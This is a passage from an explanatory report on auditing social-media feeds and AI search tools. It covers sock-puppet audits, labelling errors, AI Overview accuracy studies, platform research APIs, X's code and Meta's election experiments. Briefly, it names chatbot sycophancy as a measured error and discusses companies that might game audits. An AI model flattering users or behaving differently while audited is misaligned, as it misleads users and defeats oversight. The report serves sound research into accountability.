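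A video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so the hourly counts were mostly repeats. The design effect was about 180, which reduced 173,050 relevant observations to the equivalent of 960 videos, and those came from only a few dozen accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay repeatedly shuffled the political labels among the accounts, so any remaining difference was due to chance. The test that pooled the hourly counts still gave a significant result 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the test that compared accounts.

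With 25 accounts on that issue, the study could rule out only a very large gap in reach, so it doesn't prove that TikTok treats both sides equally. The results are compatible with a randomly chosen pro-Israeli account having greater reach than a randomly chosen account from the other side about 75% of the time.

### Accounts that don't behave like people

Volunteers behave naturally but aren't typical of the population. Auditors can design sock puppets to represent any group, but the simulated behavior may not match that of any real person. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that without a benchmark against real users, nobody can know whether an effect found with simulated users exists outside the simulation. The survey-based personas that Morosini and colleagues used on X only partly solve this problem, because surveys describe people's backgrounds and opinions better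 than their online habits.

Auditors can also be wrong about what their accounts have done. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* compared the activity of accounts used in an early 2025 audit with TikTok's records of them, requested under European data protection law. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Ordinary users' records had the same gap when they used the website, but not when they used the app. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received the likes and follows whose effects the audit was meant to test.

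TikTok also banned five of the accounts before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers gave up. A platform that recognises an auditor's accounts could also treat them differently without banning them. Auditors can check for this by comparing their results with real users' feeds.

### Mistakes in labelling

Auditors can't watch every video to decide which ones are harmful, so many now use AI models to classify them and check a sample by hand. According to KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), one human checker in the institute's TikTok advertising audit agreed with the model about an advertisement's topic in 95% of cases, and the other agreed in 85%. The checkers disagreed partly because beauty and fashion overlap, so the model's measured accuracy depended on who was checking.

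KInIT reports that the mistakes were spread about equally between categories and concludes that they introduced no systematic bias. But such mistakes can still distort the results when one category is much rarer than another. For example, if 2% of the 10,000 videos in a feed are harmful, a model that flags 90% of harmful videos and 5% of harmless ones will correctly flag 180 videos and wrongly flag 490. The measured share of harmful content will be 6.7% instead of 2%. In a feed with twice as much harmful content, the measured share will be 8.4%, so a real doubling will look like an increase of a quarter. Auditors can correct for this if they hand-check enough flagged and unflagged videos to estimate both error rates.

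The test videos also need to resemble those in the feed. For an audit of polarising topics on TikTok, KInIT measured 95% to 98% accuracy in recognising a video's topic. But it had collected the test videos with searches such as "proof earth is flat", which probably return clearer cases than a live feed.

Even with perfect labels, researchers would have to decide what to count. Yesilada and Lewandowsky found that some YouTube studies used conspiracy videos as a stand-in for extremist ones. A study that counts videos about alien reptiles as extremist will find more extremism than one that counts only calls for violence.

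### Results that expire

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to repeat two earlier audits, one of them more than three years old. The work took about nine person-months. One team's published code was missing essential parts, and the other team's link to its code no longer worked. One of the original audits had followed interest in a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed its pages, and it changed them again several times during the new study.

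The results had changed as well. The feeds of two identical accounts were 35% similar in the older audit but only 10% similar in the new one, judging by the videos' hashtags. The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but the new one found that watch time did.

TikTok may have changed its recommender, but the missing likes and follows could also explain the difference, since following can't have much influence if TikTok doesn't register it. The results also depended on the measure used. Watching a random selection of videos for longer had the strongest effect when judged by hashtags, but seemed to have no personalising effect when judged by the popularity of the recommended videos. Most tests used only one pair of accounts, so the new ranking of influences is no more reliable than the old one.

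Some of the disagreement about YouTube may also arise because the audits were done at different times. One study in Yesilada and Lewandowsky's review followed YouTube over time and found that it recommended fewer and fewer conspiracy videos. An earlier and a later audit can therefore differ and both be right, but neither shows what YouTube recommends today.

### One country standing for all

*The DSA's Blind Spot* lists a focus on the United States, on English and on oversimplified users among the weaknesses of current audits. Language can distort comparisons within a single study too. In Ibrahim and Girmay's data, the pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israeli ones hardly ever did, so differences between the two sides could also reflect differences in language and audience. The median pro-Palestinian account was also 3.6 times as large as the median pro-Israeli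 one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower.

Political categories from one country also fit others poorly. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, far-left French users saw about twice as many tweets from some far-right politicians as they would have in a chronological feed. This makes no sense on a left-right scale alone, but it does with a second scale for hostility to elites, which both groups share. An auditor using only the American left-right division would have found the pattern but not the likely reason for it.

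### How to make audits stronger

Preregistration means fixing the analysis plan before looking at the results. Ibrahim and Girmay decided in advance to compare accounts, and on which topics and outcomes. They also identified 24 defensible ways to analyse their data. Of these, 19 gave a significant result, some in one direction and some in the other, so a researcher who chose the analysis afterwards could have reported either effect or none. But preregistration doesn't fix a bad plan, such as one that wrongly counts every hourly observation as independent.

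Audit results go out of date, and the best safeguard is to repeat the audit. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* calls for continuous audits that use the same method on several platforms and simulate users more realistically. Researchers also need to keep the recommendations they collected, so that a later team can tell whether the recommender changed or people posted different videos. Chandio and colleagues add that auditors should always publish their exact settings, since a finding may hold only for a particular starting video or length of trail.

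Combining methods can make up for the weaknesses of each. Volunteers' data can show how long people scroll and how many accounts they follow, and researchers can then give their sock puppets the same habits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti published the session lengths they had measured for this purpose. Researchers can also test cause and effect without a platform's help, as they have done on X by running randomised experiments through a browser extension. Ibrahim and Girmay's proposal to reserve causal claims for randomised experiments on the platform itself is therefore too strict.

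Shared tools reduce the work all of this takes. In KInIT's AI-Auditology project, auditors describe a scenario once, in general terms, then adapt it to TikTok or YouTube Shorts. The software runs the accounts, labels each video and selects the account's reaction. A person still has to help create the accounts because of phone checks and anti-bot puzzles. KInIT has published the code and data from its TikTok audits. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used another open-source tool, SOAP, to run accounts on TikTok during the 2024 US presidential campaign and on Instagram before Germany's 2025 election.

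With common tools, a second team can repeat an audit without rebuilding it first. But teams that use the same software and labelling model may also make the same mistakes. Their agreement is more convincing if each has checked its own sample by hand.

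## How can answers written by AI search tools be audited?

Audits of ordinary search results compare lists of links. But for many searches, Google now puts an AI Overview above the links, a summary that its Gemini language model writes from web pages. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Perplexity also search the web and reply in prose.

Answers written by AI lack much of what earlier audits relied on. The model writes each answer anew, so the same question can produce different wording, and even different facts, without any personalisation. The answers have no fixed ranking to compare position by position. They may cite no sources, or cite a page that doesn't support them. A chatbot also uses the user's earlier messages in the conversation as input, which personalises the answer. Someone who mentioned a tight budget earlier may get different hotel suggestions from someone who didn't.

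### Choosing the questions and repeating them

Auditors should decide on their questions in advance, because otherwise they can keep asking until they have enough bad answers. Their choice of questions also affects the result. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covered 55,393 searches taken from Google's lists of trending queries in March and April 2026. Half of these searches were about sport. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. In an experiment with ordinary American users in early 2026, the figure was about 41%. An estimate of how often Google shows AI summaries therefore means little unless the auditor says whose searches it covers.

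An audit has to ask each question several times because the answers vary from run to run. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) asked four AI tools for places to eat and drink in Bali and repeated each question three to ten times over a week. On the Jaccard index, which is 1 when two lists contain the same items, answers to the same question had an average overlap of 0.45 for Gemini, 0.40 for Perplexity, 0.29 for ChatGPT and 0.22 for Claude. Rewording the question without changing its meaning lowered the overlap to 0.30 for Gemini and 0.19 for Perplexity. When Pitenin asked some of the questions again two weeks later, the answers differed about as much as they had within the week, so most of the variation was chance rather than change over time.

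Repeating a question also catches occasional errors. If a tool gives a dangerous answer in one run out of ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, while 20 runs have an 88% chance of catching it. But extra questions help more than extra repeats when estimating a tool's overall error rate, just as extra accounts help more than extra videos per account in an audit of a feed.

Each question should start a new conversation unless the auditor wants to study the effect of earlier messages, which then have to be the same for every tool. Pitenin put personal details in the question itself, using eight invented personas, including a remote worker who needed good wifi and a couple planning a date.

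### Scoring the answers

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split each AI Overview into individual factual claims, about 13 on average, and check each claim against the pages the overview cited. The table gives the results for 98,020 claims.

| What the check found | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
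| The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The researchers counted the claims in the last three rows as unsupported. These make up 11.0% of all claims, or between one and two per summary. For example, one AI Overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, while the cited pages described a flyby.

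Checking whether cited pages support a claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true, since an unsupported claim may be correct and a cited page may be wrong. The software also skipped cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which were among the most cited sites, so some claims in the last row may have had support there.

Google describes AI Overviews as backed up by top web results, but nearly 30% of the sites they cited were missing from the first page of results for the same search. The cited sites were more credible than those on the first page, averaging 0.73 versus 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, though only 60% of the cited links and 49% of the first-page links had a score. Citing more credible sites didn't make the claims much better supported, so an auditor has to check both the credibility of the sites and the support for the claims.

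Omissions are harder to score, because the auditor first has to decide what a complete answer would contain. For medical searches, *Does the Citation Matter* (2026) uses a language model to grade each AI Overview against criteria that physicians wrote. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) looked for problems without an answer key. For 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, it compared the AI Overview with the featured snippet, an extract from a web page that Google also displays prominently. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. The comparison doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

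Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories by failing on context and judgement.

Because such judgements are partly subjective, at least two people should score a sample independently. The percentage of cases in which they agree can look impressive just because most answers are fine, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

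κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each judge 90% of claims to be supported, and they agree on 90% of claims. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44 (0.08/0.18). The two raters who checked 100 of the model's verdicts for Xu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.94. After they settled their differences, the model's verdict matched theirs in 98 cases. The model was worse at splitting the summaries into facts. In a sample of 100, it missed about 17% of the facts, so a similar share of the full set probably went unchecked.

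### Journalists as judges

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, used human judges throughout their 2025 study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four AI assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

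| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

When asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and linked to an unrelated video from *The Telegraph*. The assistants did worst on fast-moving or disputed subjects. 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

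Only 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, so the 45% doesn't mean that nearly half were false. Every question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would do, so the sourcing figures may not apply to ordinary use. The judges worked for news organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content. Project teams reviewed every significant problem that the journalists had flagged, but the BBC and EBU don't describe any measure of how often two journalists would have rated the same answer the same way. Each broadcaster put each question to each assistant only once per language, so a difference between the Finnish and Italian answers to one question could be due to chance.

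The study describes the tools as they were in mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. But more people now use chatbots for news: 10% in the Reuters Institute's latest international survey, up from 7% the year before, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

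A companion toolkit by the BBC and EBU classifies the errors, and other auditors could use it as a scoring scheme. One category is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. To measure sycophancy, auditors would need pairs of conversations that differ only in the opinion the user reveals.

### Restaurants that the tools never mention

Most audits can examine only what appears in the answers. For the Bali audit, published in August 2026, Pitenin first compiled a census of the 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars that Google listed in and around Canggu and Ubud, to establish what the tools could have recommended. Pitenin then collected 2,208 answers to 96 questions from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

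The four tools never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, they left out 72.6%. The answers contained 9,791 recommendations, about two for every venue, so random picks would have missed only about 13%. But people don't want random recommendations, and a guidebook or an ordinary search would also leave out much of the market. Although the audit shows that the tools' recommendations are concentrated, it doesn't show that they are more concentrated than the ones people used before.

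Pitenin also examined which venues the tools recommended. Venues with their own website had 1.92 times the odds of being recommended, after adjustment for the other factors. Star ratings had no detectable association with whether a venue appeared (odds ratio 0.89, where 1 means no association), but among the venues that did appear, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first. A website may just be a sign of a well-run business, so building one won't necessarily bring recommendations.

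The audit also tested the common belief that a listing on Foursquare, an open directory of places, helps AI tools find a business. In the preliminary analysis, a listing had an odds ratio of 1.70, which suggested a strong effect. Pitenin then corrected errors in the software that matched names in the answers to venues in the census. With the same answers, the odds ratio fell to 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.13), and the apparent effect disappeared.

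The matching errors were related to whether a venue was missing from Foursquare, which can create a false effect. Suppose the tools recommend 20 of 100 listed venues and 20 of 100 unlisted ones, so the true odds ratio is 1. If the software fails to recognise seven of the recommended unlisted venues, perhaps because the answers use nicknames, it will count only 13. The measured odds ratio will then be (20/80) / (13/87), or 1.67.

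A second false result came from the census. Pitenin had added 70 venues by looking up names that the AI tools had mentioned, and that lookup didn't collect opening hours. Venues with listed hours therefore seemed to have only about half the odds of being recommended (0.54).

The tools seldom invented places. Pitenin found one name that was probably made up, but 93 recommendations for places that had closed permanently. An auditor who didn't check whether places were still open would have counted most of those 93 as good answers.

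The results cover English-language questions about one tourist area. Pitenin also used companies' interfaces for software developers, which can give different answers from the consumer apps. Norly, which funded and conducted the study, sells tools to businesses that want AI assistants to recommend them. But it published the analysis plan before the main data collection, and the Foursquare result did not give it a product to sell.

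### Do people check the sources?

Citations in AI answers protect readers only if someone follows them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults, including 68,879 Google searches from March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

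Pew Research Center had the web addresses people visited but not the result pages they saw. To find out which searches produced a summary, it ran them again in April, by which time Google's results may have changed. The searches that produced summaries also differ in kind from those that didn't. Google shows summaries more often for questions, and someone who wants to know a date may not need to click on anything even without a summary.

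Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen dealt with both problems in the experiment that produced the 41% figure. *No Cure Without Evidence* (Radsch, 2026) describes how 1,065 American adults installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid AI Overviews and closed the gap they left on the page. A control group saw Google as usual, and a third group got AI Mode, Google's search that answers every query with AI. On searches where an AI Overview would normally appear, people made 0.62 clicks to websites per search when it was hidden and 0.37 when it was shown, a reduction that Agarwal (2026) puts at 39.8%. Showing the overview raised the share of searches that led to no website from 54% to 73%. Only about 7% of the remaining clicks came from citations in the overview.

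The experiment confirms that AI summaries reduce clicks, but 46% of its searches without a summary led to a website, compared with 15% in Pew's study. The studies covered different searches and used different definitions, and Pew may have missed clicks on links that no longer appeared in the results by April.

Participants rated their searches no better with AI Overviews than without them, and Radsch concludes that users gain nothing. The ratings aren't enough to show this, because people may not know whether an answer left them better or worse informed.

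### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in law

On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental well-being.

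In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that OpenAI will have to commission independent audits and publish a repository of the ads it shows. They argue that the risk assessment should also cover how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data from OpenAI. AlgorithmWatch is already requesting such data from Google to investigate whether AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

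The designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the law has no category for AI services, so ChatGPT qualified through its search function. That function has 159.1 million users in the EU, who are only some of the chatbot's users. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the question. If it decides that the rest doesn't count, an answer about an election might be covered only if ChatGPT searched the web for it.

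## What do platforms' own data interfaces and published code leave out?

Output audits are laborious and their results go out of date, so getting the same information from the companies would save researchers a lot of work. Some platforms let approved researchers query a database of posts through a research API. X has published much of the code behind its feed, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has run large experiments with academics. Outsiders couldn't have produced this material themselves, but it has gaps that affect the questions auditors most want to answer.

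### Asking for posts that users had seen

The DSA requires very large platforms to give researchers access to publicly accessible data, and most do so through research APIs. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer checked how complete these APIs are against their own record of what two accounts were shown. They ran one account on Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and one on TikTok's "For You" feed in January and February 2025, around Germany's federal election. (An appendix swaps the two periods, but the main text and the table of account settings both give the dates used here.) They recorded over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours. Both feeds recommend only posts from public accounts, so an API for public data should include every recorded post.

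Between March and June 2025, the researchers requested the same posts from the TikTok Research API and the Meta Content Library. On TikTok, they could look up each video by the number in its web address. Meta replaces Instagram's identifiers with its own, so they had to find each creator first and then search for the caption. They checked another 114 posts by hand because these had no caption or shared one with other posts.

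Researchers who looked up posts through the platforms' APIs found about 75% of the TikTok posts and about 50% of the Instagram posts. The APIs return no reason when a post is missing, so the researchers couldn't divide the total loss among its causes, but they measured several causes separately.

Meta's library leaves out accounts with too few followers. The table shows how many of the recorded Instagram posts each version of this rule would exclude.

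| Minimum number of followers | When it applied | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 to November 2025 | 11.45% |
| 100 | Since November 2025 | 2.47% |

The 25,000-follower minimum excluded so many posts because Instagram often recommends posts by small accounts. Under the current rule, a repeat of the study would probably find far more than half of the posts. The minimum can't fully explain why half the posts were missing, because Meta had already lowered it to 1,000 when the researchers ran their queries. Some of the other missing posts had probably been deleted in the intervening months.

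TikTok has no minimum but leaves out creators under 18. That removed only 0.64% of posts from this feed, though it could matter a lot in a study of teenagers. New material can also take up to two days to reach the API on TikTok, and up to four for new accounts on Meta's platforms. Live streams never reach the APIs, and neither do Instagram Stories, which normally disappear after 24 hours. The test accounts didn't record these formats, so the study couldn't measure how much of people's viewing they make up.

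### Why the gaps hide risks

In three checks in February and March 2025, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the recorded TikTok posts were no longer accessible. Creators may have deleted them or made their accounts private, or TikTok may have removed them. At each check, at least 7% of the inaccessible posts had more than a million plays.

At the last check, 53.57% of political posts were still online, compared with 79.15% of the others. However, political posts made up only about a tenth of the TikTok feed. The instructions for the language model that sorted the posts also focused on support for the AfD, so these figures may not apply to political posts in general.

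Losses like these bias research on risk, because platforms remove posts for being harmful. Suppose a feed shows 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful. The platform later removes 60 of those, and users delete 90 of the harmless ones. A researcher who then queries the API will find 850 posts, 40 of them harmful, and will estimate the harmful share at 4.7% instead of 10%. A platform that removes harmful posts only after millions of people have seen them could therefore look almost the same in the API data as one that never recommends them.

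Collecting the data early doesn't solve this problem. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their datasets at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available through the API. Meta sends researchers lists of posts they must delete.

The APIs also omit information about the posts they do include. In a 2023 count, researchers found that TikTok's API offered 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sent to the browser. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields and Meta's API supplied 100. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record whether Instagram had reviewed a post for safety, made it harder to share or identified it as AI-generated. Many of the others may be trivial, so the counts alone are a poor measure of how much useful information is missing. But researchers need the moderation fields to study whether a platform limits the spread of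 harmful posts.

Query limits restrict the scale of research. Meta allows 1,000 queries in any seven days, and TikTok allows 1,000 a day. The test accounts saw 200 to 300 posts in about an hour of browsing. If each post needed its own query, Meta's weekly allowance would cover about four days of one person's feed, at an hour a day. Meta also limits researchers to 500,000 comments a week, while the ten most discussed posts in the study had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each.

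Even a complete API wouldn't replace an audit of a feed. It could show which public posts spread widely, but not who saw each post or what else was in their feeds, so a researcher couldn't use it to find out whether TikTok shows more diet videos to teenagers than to adults.

Since November 2025, platforms have also published catalogues of the internal data that approved researchers can request. fg-zettelkasten's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), a summary of a study by Annabell, reports that Meta and Google mostly link to existing datasets and APIs. Zalando, a fashion retailer, lists more, including A/B tests and documents on moderation. In July 2026, the European Commission accepted a plan in which X promised "appropriate volumes of data". Bekavac and Palmieri's *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026) points out that nobody has defined "appropriate".

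### Reading X's code backwards

Source code might explain why a post appears in someone's feed. X's 2025 release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish, so for their November 2026 audit, Bekavac and Mayer started with the code that assembles the timeline and traced each decision back to the programs and data behind it. When a decision depended on something X hadn't published, they recorded a dead end. They also graded each component by how much of it an auditor can inspect.

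| Level | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible for ranking |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The reduction in score for posts by strangers |
| Interface only | A request to an unpublished program and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels for posts |
| Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

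A single post can pass through several of these levels. For example, X might show a reply by a paying "verified" user to someone who doesn't follow them. Under the published code, the reply must be less than 48 hours old. The code also lists about 35 sources that supply posts by strangers, but settings outside the code determine which of them run. X hasn't published the model or the weights that then score the reply, so an auditor can follow every step and still not know whether the reply would appear.

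Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, ten of them in the two levels that are hardest to inspect. The missing pieces include the ranking model and its weights, the definitions of Grok's labels, and the criteria for "evergreen" posts, which can qualify for extra routes into people's feeds. X has legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. For example, spammers could use the full moderation rules to evade them. But outsiders can't check whether such reasons justify each omission.

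Published code can also be misleading. X left much of its 2023 code in the 2025 release, including 36 references to settings that look like dead ends but belong to code the feed no longer uses. The 2023 software quadrupled the scores of paying verified users' posts for their followers and doubled them for everyone else. In the 2025 release, such boosts are either gone or in code that no longer runs. An auditor who didn't check which parts run could easily report an abandoned rule as current.

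Paying may still affect reach, because the ranking model receives each author's verification status. The code doesn't show whether verification raises or lowers the score. Auditors could test this by comparing the reach of similar posts from paying and non-paying accounts.

### What Grok adds

The code X released in 2025 lets Grok attach 13 annotations to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or "slop". Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. All of this is off by default, and X hasn't published the settings it uses.

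The release does not define the labels that Grok gives to posts. The 2023 code at least showed the design of the classifiers that made such judgements. Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help, but a language model may label the same post differently the second time. To find out why X removed a particular post, auditors would also need the label X stored for it.

One annotation classifies posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, it is used only for statistics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the software can also log how many posts of each kind it has shown to a particular user, and outsiders can't tell from the code whether X has turned this logging on or what X does with the records.

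All these findings describe the published code, which may differ from what X runs. Elon Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, yet the public repository had received only two substantial updates after its first release. Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse the newer January 2026 release. Their list of dead ends may be most useful to researchers making requests under the DSA, who can now ask for specific records instead of "the algorithm".

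### Meta's experiments with academics

A database of posts or source code can't show how a feed affects people. That takes an experiment, and companies can run much larger ones than outsiders can with browser extensions. In early 2020, Meta began working with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the experiments, including three that changed people's feeds.

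| Change to the feed | What people saw on Facebook | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order instead of the algorithm | Over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but almost half as much uncivil content | No significant change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts | Less political news | No significant change in polarisation |
| About a third less from like-minded sources | Less uncivil content and misinformation | No measurable change on eight measures |

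A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there was no effect. In another experiment, Meta paid users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. fg-zettelkasten's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* summarises a critique by Munger, who notes that the estimated effect on voting for Donald Trump was −0.026. An effect of that size would matter in a close election, but the estimate did not meet the project's threshold for statistical significance.

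In Meta's 2020 US election research partnership, Meta funded the project but the academics took no money from the company. They controlled the design and interpretation of the studies but had no raw data on individual users, and Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called this "independence by permission". He said in an interview that the studies were rigorous but that the arrangement shouldn't be a model for others (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

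Wagner gave an example of how such an arrangement can limit research. One team wanted network data on who follows whom and understood that Meta had refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, and that another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

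### A control group whose feed changed

The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and its control group kept Facebook's algorithmic feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to that feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims. The published study of the experiment didn't report these changes.

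The experiment found that untrustworthy sources' share of content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that such sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share during the experiment was 59. Reversing a 24% fall would raise it to 78 (59/0.76), so the share under Facebook's normal algorithm would have been roughly 22% lower than in the chronological feed, not 41%.

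The true correction is uncertain because the fall overlapped with only a little over half of the experiment, the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the amount of misinformation in circulation was also changing.

According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time. They agreed that readers shouldn't apply the result to other periods but stood by their overall conclusions. Their paper had also warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner said Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

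The criticism seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, though that finding also depends on a comparison with an unusual feed. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could adjust its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it. They present no evidence that Meta did this, and the election gave Meta another reason for the changes.

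Academics in the project couldn't get a full account of the measures either. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) examined about a billion posts that American adults had reshared. Between July and December 2020, the number of misinformation posts with at least 100 reshares fell by about 90%, compared with about 30% for all posts with that many. Some of the fall coincided with the emergency measures, but other patterns suggested undocumented changes. The academics asked Meta for more details and didn't receive them, so they worked out the timeline from public sources.

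### Is it enough to see the outputs?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to examine a model's inner workings as well as its outputs, and to see material such as code, documentation and details of how the company uses the system. For example, an audit of X's outputs can show that its feed favours right-leaning posts, but not whether the cause is the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or paid verification. A regulator would need to know the cause before telling X what to change.

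*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides evidence about the actual system without requiring an understanding of its inner workings. It also treats repeated queries as a faithful guide to how an AI system behaves in practice. That assumption is safer for a model that answers any query than for a feed, where test accounts may get special treatment.

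In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that the value of access to a model's internals depends on the audit question. They trained small neural networks to audit other models, and varied how much internal access, how many queries and how much computing capacity each auditor had. Extra queries and computing capacity helped more than internal access when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input.

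Goyal and colleagues tested classifiers and language models, not feeds. If the same pattern holds for feeds, auditors measuring how much political content X shows older users would gain more from extra accounts than from the code. Auditors who suspect that X treats their accounts differently would need X's internal records.

| Kind of access | What are people shown? | Why are they shown it? | How does it affect them? |
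|---|---|---|---|
| Output audit | Yes, for the accounts or volunteers studied | Only by testing possible causes one at a time | Only with an experiment, such as re-ranking feeds in the browser |
| Research API | Only which public posts exist and how widely they spread | No | No |
| Published code | No | Partly: the possible steps, but not the live settings | No |
| Joint experiment with the company | Yes, if the company supplies the data | Only for features the company agrees to vary | Yes, for the people and period studied |

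Researchers also need independent evidence to check the official material. They can't tell from an API alone which posts it lacks, or from published code alone whether the company runs it. Bekavac and Mayer could measure the gaps in the APIs only because they had recorded the feeds themselves, so researchers would still need output audits even if official access were much better.

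## Can a platform lawfully stop an outside audit?

A platform can obstruct an audit by banning scraping and fake accounts in its terms of service and closing the accounts of anyone who breaks those terms. It can also block automated browsers, charge for data that used to be free, or shut down a research tool. It can threaten to sue researchers, or actually sue them. Most of this is lawful in the United States, where no general law requires platforms to help researchers or even tolerate them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act limits what the largest platforms may do, but enforcement is recent and researchers have so far obtained little from it.

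### Closing the tools

Twitter and Meta once gave researchers data voluntarily. Academics could collect tweets in bulk through a free API, and CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, tracked how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Boutopoulou (2026) writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free academic API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. Twitter, renamed X, sold a "Pro" level of access for $5,000 a month, according to Bekavac and Palmieri. Meta offered its Content Library instead, but researchers have to apply for access and it leaves out some of the posts people see.

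A company that shares data voluntarily can usually stop, so platforms that closed their data tools probably acted lawfully in the United States. Since 2023, the EU has required the largest platforms to give researchers some way to get public data, even if they close other tools.

### Facebook and two browser extensions

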